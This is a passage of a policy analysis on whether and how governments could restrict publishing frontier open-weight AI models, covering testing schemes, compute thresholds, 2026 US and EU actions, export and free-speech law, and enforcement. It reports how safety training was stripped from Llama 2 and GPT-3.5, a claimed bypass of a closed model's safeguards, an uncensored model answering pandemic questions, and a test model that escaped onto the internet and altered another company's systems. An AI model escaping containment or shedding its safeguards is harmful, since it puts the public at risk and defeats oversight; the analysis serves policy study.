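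The proposal depends on whether findings about a small model also apply to a large one. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters and found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They then transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it reduced how often triggering the behaviour worked from almost every time to less than 5% of the time. These models are far smaller than a frontier system, and Upadhyay and colleagues admit that some behaviours may appear only at a larger scale.

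A small analog that resembles the large model closely enough to help safety researchers may also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may be able to find weaknesses in a closed model by studying a similar open one. Analogs are also too weak by design to replace the original, so they would not satisfy people who want open weights for practical work.

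### Open unless proven too dangerous

The schemes based on tests or tiers generally require evidence of safety before a developer may publish a frontier model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for the opposite default, under which developers could publish any model unless it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce by less burdensome means. Regulators would decide what is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against the benefits of release, and could not rely on speculative forecasts.

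The essay accepts that a government might require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and record why they decided to publish. It disagrees with Anthropic less about testing than about who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. It also says other people can often reduce a danger without restricting the model. For example, DNA suppliers can control dangerous orders and security companies can repair software.

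The essay's claim that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages was plausible in August 2025, but in 2026 both open and closed models completed simulated network attacks on their own. The essay's rule could still permit restrictions on the strongest hacking models if regulators accepted those tests as proof of danger. The rule is harder to defend when the threat is a contagious virus, because convincing proof might arrive only with the catastrophe. Requiring proof of safety instead could let officials withhold useful models indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use.

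### One model under three schemes

Suppose a developer wants to publish a large model. It passes the cyber test because it is no better at hacking than models already in circulation, but it fails the biology test because it gives novices substantial help in making a known virus once testers remove its refusals.

Under Anthropic's framework, a significant risk of catastrophe in any one category is enough for the agency to act, so the good cyber result would not make up for the bad biology result. But the evaluator would judge the model as deployed, with its safeguards active. If the company kept the weights and blocked dangerous requests on its own servers, the model might be acceptable, and ordinary customers could use it. Publishing the weights would let users run the model without those blocks, and the company would then risk a fine and a bar on releasing its next model.

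Toh and Jain's proposed regulator would put the whole model in the top tier if its biology score passed the frontier danger threshold. Vetted laboratories could use it under supervision. Anthropic's framework might allow hosted access for a small software company that wanted the model only for programming, but under Toh and Jain's proposal the company would get no access unless the regulator vetted it.

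Under the AI Frontiers rule, the developer could publish the model unless the government showed that the danger outweighed the benefits and that less burdensome measures, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, would not be enough. The outcome could depend on the type of evidence. If the government relied on the model's answers to a written test, the developer could reply that answering questions about viruses is not the same as helping someone grow one. A laboratory trial in which novices succeeded far more often with the model than without it would be much harder to dismiss.

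The developer might also try to repair the model by filtering its training data, the method tested in *Deep Ignorance*, but would have to repeat an expensive training run.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold based on training computation is attractive because officials can apply it before a model is built. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵, and so fall below Anthropic's threshold, in about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

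Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold by reusing parts of existing models, fine-tuning a smaller model or letting a model do more computation while it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer may need only 10²⁴ training operations to match an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶. The existing threshold rules covered in the paper impose no duties on computation after training.

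*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends computing thresholds as a practical stand-in for risk, partly because tests of dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has imagined. It proposes letting regulators revise the thresholds quickly, guided by broad tests of ability. But lowering a threshold also brings more harmless models under the rules. Toh and Jain would use computation only to set a model's minimum tier, and would rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models belong in the top tier.

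Hassabis avoids the problem by using benchmark scores, which the standards body might update every three months. Axios reports that he expects laboratories to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That may be true of companies that sell closed models, but a developer that would lose the right to publish its weights has a reason to score just below the threshold. Officials could make this harder by keeping the test questions secret, but secrecy has drawbacks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) found that developers did not know which models the US government's voluntary review framework covered.

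### Models that change after the test

Users can turn an open-weight model that passed its tests into one that would fail them. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A regulator could require anyone who modifies a model to test it again, but would be unlikely to find out about every modification. The regulator also could not reliably limit this requirement to large modifications, because removing safeguards takes too little computation to cross any meaningful threshold, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

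That paper concludes that restricting the distribution of weights misses the real problem, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its fine-tuning service. The risk is lower with a closed model, though, because the provider can notice such an attack and revoke the customer's access.

The most practical proposal is to make the original developer attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did in its own way with Inkling. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such tests as necessary because testing the unaltered model shows only the minimum that its most dangerous altered version can do.

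Testers cannot try every way of altering an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that even ordinary fine-tuning can vary in training method, speed and length, and that testing every combination would take too much computing power. Users can also merge two models or edit one directly. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much money and skill to assume an attacker has. Attackers will also have better tools a year after a model is released.

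### What tests cannot settle

Even a thorough test covers only the dangers someone thought to look for. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach top scores on old benchmarks, and evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. Nguyen and colleagues are also wary of letting the industry pay for its own evaluation. They compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which had the companies they rated as customers and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

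Under one proposal, neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe", and companies would pay only for shared testing equipment. Anthropic suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. Khan questions whether private evaluators are necessary, since the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for the government to test directly. Both private evaluators and the government would need scarce experts, whom AI companies can pay far more.

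Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. This would work well for a hosted system but not for private copies of an open-weight model. Khan finds the same problem with OpenAI's proposed duty to report serious incidents. Government testers could keep examining a published model and warn the public about new dangers. To learn from real use before releasing the weights, a developer would have to run the model as a monitored service for longer than the twelve days Moonshot planned for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

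## What have the United States and the European Union done, and what does the law allow?

Neither American nor EU law forbids a company to publish the weights of a frontier model. The EU does impose duties on developers of the largest models, and these duties apply even if they publish the weights. The US government has relied on advice, voluntary agreements and export controls. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two closed models, and in July it considered banning Chinese open models but dropped the idea.

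### American policy before June 2026

In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign and be ready to act later.

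In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open-weight release would have reduced the number of controlled models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, several analysts called the exemption for published weights a loophole. It was one if the rule was meant to keep dangerous abilities from hostile governments, since a developer could avoid the licence by publishing the weights.

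The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American developers to release open-weight models.

Some US states have passed their own laws. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it lets them publish weights.

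### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government review their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

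Accounts of the danger differ. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts.

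Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The remaining controls ended a few days later. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that customers would begin to regain access on 1 July.

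The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic had not published the weights of either model.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model anyone could run in any country. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser present both announcements as responses to the directive, but Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the directive is a better explanation for the advertising than for the release.

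### Kimi K3 and the July debate

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In blind tests of web programming, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, opposed new controls and blamed calls for them on hysteria, fear and companies that wanted regulation to protect their business.

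By 20 July, other administration officials were reportedly reviving an earlier push to ban leading Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The same week, officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add the company to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

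The cybersecurity argument weakened on 23 July, when British and American government testers found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best closed models. But K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, published an open letter against restrictions (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and a later version posted by Microsoft lists 273 (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Anthropic is not among them, and Amodei replied that the company wanted mandatory testing, not a ban.

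The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models are also dangerous because they make a few suppliers single points of failure. They ask the government to act against unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general. Amodei rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

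The length of the list is better evidence of commercial interest in open models than of their safety. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out those chips, and many of the smaller signatories build products on other people's models.

The administration did not impose the ban. The letter may not have been the reason, because officials had begun to defend open models earlier that week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), published on the day of the letter, describes a policy of supporting open weights while treating covert, large-scale distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. The threat of sanctions remained, but it concerned how a Chinese company had built its model and would not in itself limit what American companies could publish.

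### The voluntary framework, the September accord and Congress

The review promised in Trump's June order apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press in August, attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The administration has published little about the framework, so its exact limits are uncertain.

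MacCarthy points out that if the framework leaves out open models, Meta could release Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish, without the review that a closed model would face. During a security test of the previous version, the closed Muse Spark 1.1, a contractor's mistake let the model onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Excluding open models makes sense as a way to protect small developers from delay, but less so for a company of Meta's size.

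On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amazon, which had published the weights of Ergo two days earlier, was not among them. An auditor might improve how a company decides whether to publish a model, but none of the announced steps would stop a company from publishing one.

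In early December, Congress was considering tighter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. These controls could slow the training of the next Chinese model without affecting weights that are already public. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was meanwhile urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

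### The European Union's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork, but not for the most powerful models, which it classes as presenting "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its abilities are high enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others based on their abilities.

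| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Safety tests, measures to reduce risk, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

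To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that licences with extra conditions for large users don't count. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 would qualify, but Kimi K3's custom licence probably would not.

Whether K3 also presents systemic risk depends partly on how much text Moonshot used. A common estimate of training computation is:

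operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With about 50 billion active parameters, K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations after training on roughly 33 trillion tokens. A developer whose model passes this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the category.

Under these duties, a developer must assess what its model could do and reduce the risk, but may still publish it afterwards. According to the act's preamble, early notification is especially useful for open-source models because a developer may struggle to put compliance measures in place after release. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

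Most people who modify a general-purpose model don't take on a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, those duties apply only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original computation. An attacker can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that, though other laws could still punish what the attacker does with the altered model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay separate rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal left the systemic-risk duties and the limited open-source exemption in place.

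The American review framework reportedly excludes open models, while the EU exempts them from only some of its requirements and does not extend that exemption to sufficiently powerful models. A developer therefore has to meet the EU's requirements to release a model worldwide, but can avoid them by keeping the model off the EU market. Meta has done this with some versions of Llama by excluding European users in the licence.

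### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June directive rested on an unusual reading of export law. The Commerce Department's regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, as well as "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there. A company that gave a foreign engineer the weights of a controlled model would probably be making a deemed export. But a customer who uses Fable never receives the weights, which stay on the provider's servers.

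Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that calling this a release is a stretch. The department stated in 2016 that technology is not released just because someone could access it. In three earlier opinions, cited by Mayer Brown, it told companies that foreign customers could use cloud software without that counting as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote use, which suggests that it doesn't already have it.

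The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because users can distill it. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rules exclude that version. The essay argues that it would be inconsistent to treat distillation more strictly, since distillation is harder and produces a less complete copy.

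The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory would support blocking certain answers about weapons, but it would be a weaker basis for the June directive, which covered every use of the two models.

The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although its order applied to foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls ended about a week later, so the court had less reason to decide whether they were lawful.

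If courts accepted the department's reading, officials could decide which foreigners may use any hosted American model. They would have more power over closed models than over open ones, and a developer that feared an order restricting foreign access could protect itself by publishing the weights.

### Why published material escapes export control

US export regulations do not apply to software or technology that its owner has made public without limits on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption reflects free-speech principles and the difficulty of keeping public documents from foreign readers. If the Commerce Department put frontier weights back on its control list and changed nothing else, a developer would need a licence to send them to a customer in Brazil but could still post them publicly without one.

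The State Department could narrow the exemption, as it did for printed guns. In May 2013 it ordered Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to Huang. The group sued in 2015, arguing that the order was a prior restraint, a government act that stops speech before it reaches anyone. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case continued. The court gave great weight to national security and did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

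The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the change on procedural grounds. In 2020 the government moved most of these files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, where the exemption for published material would have left them uncontrolled. The Commerce Department therefore wrote an exception that keeps files under control, even after someone posts them online, if a printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a gun.

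It could write a similar exception for model weights above some threshold of danger. A machine can use weights directly, as it can the gun files, but weights have many more lawful uses, so a rule about them would affect far more people and face stronger objections in court. The rule would also apply mainly to American developers.

Export controls are less suited to a Chinese model that Americans want to download, because the file is entering the country. The Entity List restricts what American companies send to a listed firm, although Axios reports that listing the Chinese laboratories would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. A 2019 executive order on foreign communications technology fits better. The Commerce Department used that order in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

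However, the order draws on a sanctions law in which Congress protected "informational materials" from such controls. Officials can rewrite the exemption in the export regulations on their own, but only Congress can remove this one. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as informational materials. Kaspersky's software also had deep access to customers' computers and received updates from the company, whereas a downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer.

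### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Supporters of open weights often cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish the source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code was expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion.

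The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion binds no court. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. The Bernstein panel did not decide whether protection extends to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read.

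Weights look more like object code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Nobody writes the individual numbers or reads them to learn what an author thinks. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as speech themselves because they are models of human expression. A court that agreed would apply its strictest test, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

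Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a position between these two. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so the answer is hard to understand as a message from any person. Still, some laws about models could be unconstitutional, such as a ban on models that criticise the president, which would plainly target ideas.

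The government's reason for a restriction may matter more than whether code counts as speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but found that the copyright law behind the order was aimed at what the program did, so they applied a less demanding test. In 2024 another appeals court, in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, refused to strike down the same law's ban on distributing such tools. The plaintiffs had by then dropped their argument that the law was invalid as applied to their own work, so the court did not decide whether the law could be applied to a particular researcher.

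By the same reasoning, a rule against publishing models that can break into hospital computers would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. The case for the rule would be weaker if officials could not show that the model had this ability, or if a similar model was already free to download.

Some information is restricted because of what readers could do with it, and the closest case concerns the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how the bomb worked, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government tried to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when a private citizen works it out. A federal judge stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly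 blocking it would only limit the press. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

Supporters of restriction can cite the decision as an example of a court accepting a prior restraint to prevent mass death. But it came from a single trial judge and depended on a statute written for that kind of information, and Congress has passed no similar law for AI. The case also collapsed once someone else had published. A government trying to hold back an American model would constantly face the same problem, because Chinese companies publish comparable ones.

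Americans may also have a right to receive foreign models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in 2025 the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China could collect data from millions of users. That reasoning would apply to Moonshot's own chat service but hardly to a copy of Kimi K3 running on a private machine.

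### A licence designed to survive in court

The First Amendment could constrain a licensing system even if courts decided that model weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that weights are probably unprotected but that limits on open release would still be an administrative prior restraint. Model releases usually also include code and technical papers, which have a stronger claim to protection.

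Vagle's October 2026 proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system is sensible. Without them, courts could strike down a licensing law after it had operated for years, suddenly leaving the government with no control over models it considered dangerous.

The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state law that barred cinemas from showing films without a censorship board's approval. A censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also prove that the material is unprotected, and a judge must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

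For a frontier model, Congress could specify in advance which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. The developer would submit the weights, and the agency might have 30 days to approve publication or ask a court to block it. The developer could not publish while the judge considered the evidence, a delay *Freedman* allows if it is short. Judges could examine dangerous test results in a closed hearing, as they do with classified documents.

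Such a process would be slower and more public than the June directive, which Anthropic received without warning or detailed reasons. It would also put the burden of proof on the government. The government might be able to meet that burden for hacking, but for biological weapons a court could find scores on written tests and expert opinion too weak to justify stopping publication.

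## Could a government stop people from obtaining and running published weights?

By the time a legislature banned a dangerous open-weight model and the courts upheld the ban, thousands of people might already have the file. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends on whom officials hold responsible: the developer, the websites that distribute weights, the cloud companies that rent out computers, the businesses that use the model, or anybody who keeps a copy. A ban aimed at frontier developers would apply to at most a handful of companies in a country, while a ban on keeping copies could extend to millions of private computers.

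### Developers and download sites

Developers are the easiest to supervise because training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so officials know which companies can do it and can require a test or a licence before release. The state would need qualified testers, and penalties large enough to outweigh the commercial gain from publishing. It could regulate Amazon and Meta this way, but not Moonshot, which publishes from China, and it could do nothing about models already in circulation.

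Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Any scheme that lets approved people download a model runs the same risk. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would also require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the country.

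After a model's weights are published, a government could order Hugging Face, the best-known site that stores such files, and others like it to delete the model and refuse new uploads of it. A site could recognise exact copies by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But the fingerprint changes if someone alters a single weight or saves the model in another format. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and many were altered versions of other models. A statistical comparison with the original can expose a lightly retrained copy, but it may miss a heavily changed one.

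Officials could instead tell sites to remove only versions with their safeguards stripped out. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked one such version of a Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered, according to Tech Policy Press. Businesses could keep using the original model if these versions were removed. The removal would delay novices more than experts, who could strip the safeguards from the original themselves.

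Ordering download sites to stop offering the weights would stop most casual users, who would not know where else to look. It would not stop people who use foreign sites or peer-to-peer networks, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no central site holds it. Kimi K3's 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to download over a very fast home connection of one gigabit per second, and about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. Between two data centres with a connection of 100 gigabits per second, it takes about two minutes.

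### Cloud companies

Cloud companies sell two services. In one, the company loads a model such as Kimi K3 onto its own machines and charges customers for each token. Officials could end that service quickly, because the company knows which models it offers. In September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare.

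In the other service, the customer rents a server and installs whatever software they like. The cloud company bills by the hour and may not know which model is running. To enforce a ban, it would have to verify its customers' identities and inspect their files.

Cloud companies are well placed for some of this work. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that these companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut off a customer at once. The largest are American, which makes US law easier to apply. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that close monitoring could reveal customers' trade secrets, that customers could move to less regulated providers abroad, and that officials with the power to cut off computing might use it against companies the governing party dislikes.

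Training is much easier to detect from billing records than use is. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks stands out, but someone who rents eight chips to run a finished model looks like any small software company. Identity checks would still give the police a name to investigate after an attack and might deter some criminals, though others would use a front company or a stolen identity.

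Khawam argues that after weights are published, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If so, large data centres and advanced chips are the most promising candidates, because they are physical and few companies supply them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November, applies to both. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials see a high risk of diversion.

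The bureau wrote the rule mainly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. The rule could slow development of the next Kimi model, but a person running the current one uses far too little computing to count as significant.

### Businesses that use the model

A government could also forbid companies to use a banned model. It could write the ban into public contracts, check compliance during audits and fine offenders. Company lawyers would enforce much of the ban themselves, since few established firms would risk prosecution or losing their insurance to save money on software. Commercial use would probably collapse soon after the ban took effect.

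Officials would find it harder to reach individual employees. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Those were mostly online services, which leave more traces on a company network than a model on an employee's own computer does. A company might also buy a product without knowing that its supplier had built it on a banned model.

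Restrictions would burden lawful users. American start-ups and researchers regularly use open models, and the Atlantic Council warns that a categorical ban on Chinese ones could weaken American competition. It would prefer to regulate conduct. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (July 2026) worried that new policies could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". Rules for businesses could do that even if private possession stayed legal, because few companies would build products on a model they could not sell. Just Security suggests requiring models to pass safety tests before they enter the market, so that companies would lose only the models that failed.

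### Who could run Kimi K3 privately?

Someone who has the weights but cannot use a cloud service needs a machine with enough memory to hold them, plus some working memory for the text it is processing. At half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The table compares this with the memory of several machines, as listed by their manufacturers, and gives rough 2025 prices, which vary a good deal between dealers.

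| Machine | Memory | Can it hold Kimi K3? | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | No, it would take 44 cards | $2,000 to $4,000 per card |
| Four Apple Mac Studio desktops, largest version | 2,048 GB | Yes, but it would run slowly | $40,000 |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips | 1,128 GB | No, it would take two servers | $300,000 to $400,000 per server |
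| Server with eight Nvidia B200 chips | 1,440 GB | Only just, with little working memory | $500,000 |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | About 2,300 GB | Yes | $500,000 or more |

A hobbyist would therefore struggle to run K3 well, but a university, a medium-sized company or a successful ransomware gang could afford it. Renting is much cheaper. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $960 a day. One server can also handle many users at once, so a criminal group could buy a machine and sell access to others who couldn't afford their own.

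Slower machines can cost far less. K3 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, so the computer has to read about 25 GB of weights per token. The speed of its memory therefore limits how fast it can produce text:

tokens per second ≈ memory speed in GB per second ÷ 25

The Apple machines read about 800 GB per second, which allows up to 32 tokens per second, faster than most people read. A fast solid-state drive reads about 10 GB per second, so someone who left the weights on a $300 drive and loaded them piece by piece would get roughly one token every two and a half seconds. A million tokens would take 29 days. That speed might be tolerable for a few questions about chemistry, but it would be far too slow for a long cyberattack in which the model has to read and write constantly.

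### Smaller models with the same abilities

The cost of hardware protects the public only as long as matching K3's capabilities requires a model of its size. Developers keep getting similar results from fewer parameters by using better training data or distilling larger models. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above 60% on a widely used test of general knowledge. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, about 140 times fewer.

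Halving the number of parameters halves the memory a model needs. After six halvings, a model with K3's abilities would need 22 GB and fit on one gaming card. That would take six years at one halving a year, or less than two years at the rate implied by PaLM and Phi-3-mini, about one every three and a half months. The slower estimate may be more accurate for hacking ability, because it is easier to train a small model to do well on a knowledge test than to carry out a long attack.

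Running costs are falling too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Estimates for other levels of ability range from a ninefold to a 900-fold fall per year. These figures combine the effects of smaller models, better software and cheaper chips. The paper also notes that the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 came with instructions and compressed versions for running them locally. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people with little technical skill do this on an ordinary computer.

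### Would only the law-abiding comply?

Tony Peng, who reports on AI, argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, and that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy quotes this argument in Tech Policy Press and rejects it. MacCarthy argues that an attacker would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law applies to all these companies.

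MacCarthy compares Peng's objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, with good results. They also prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, although some people break those laws. A ban would drive a dangerous model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not want to go.

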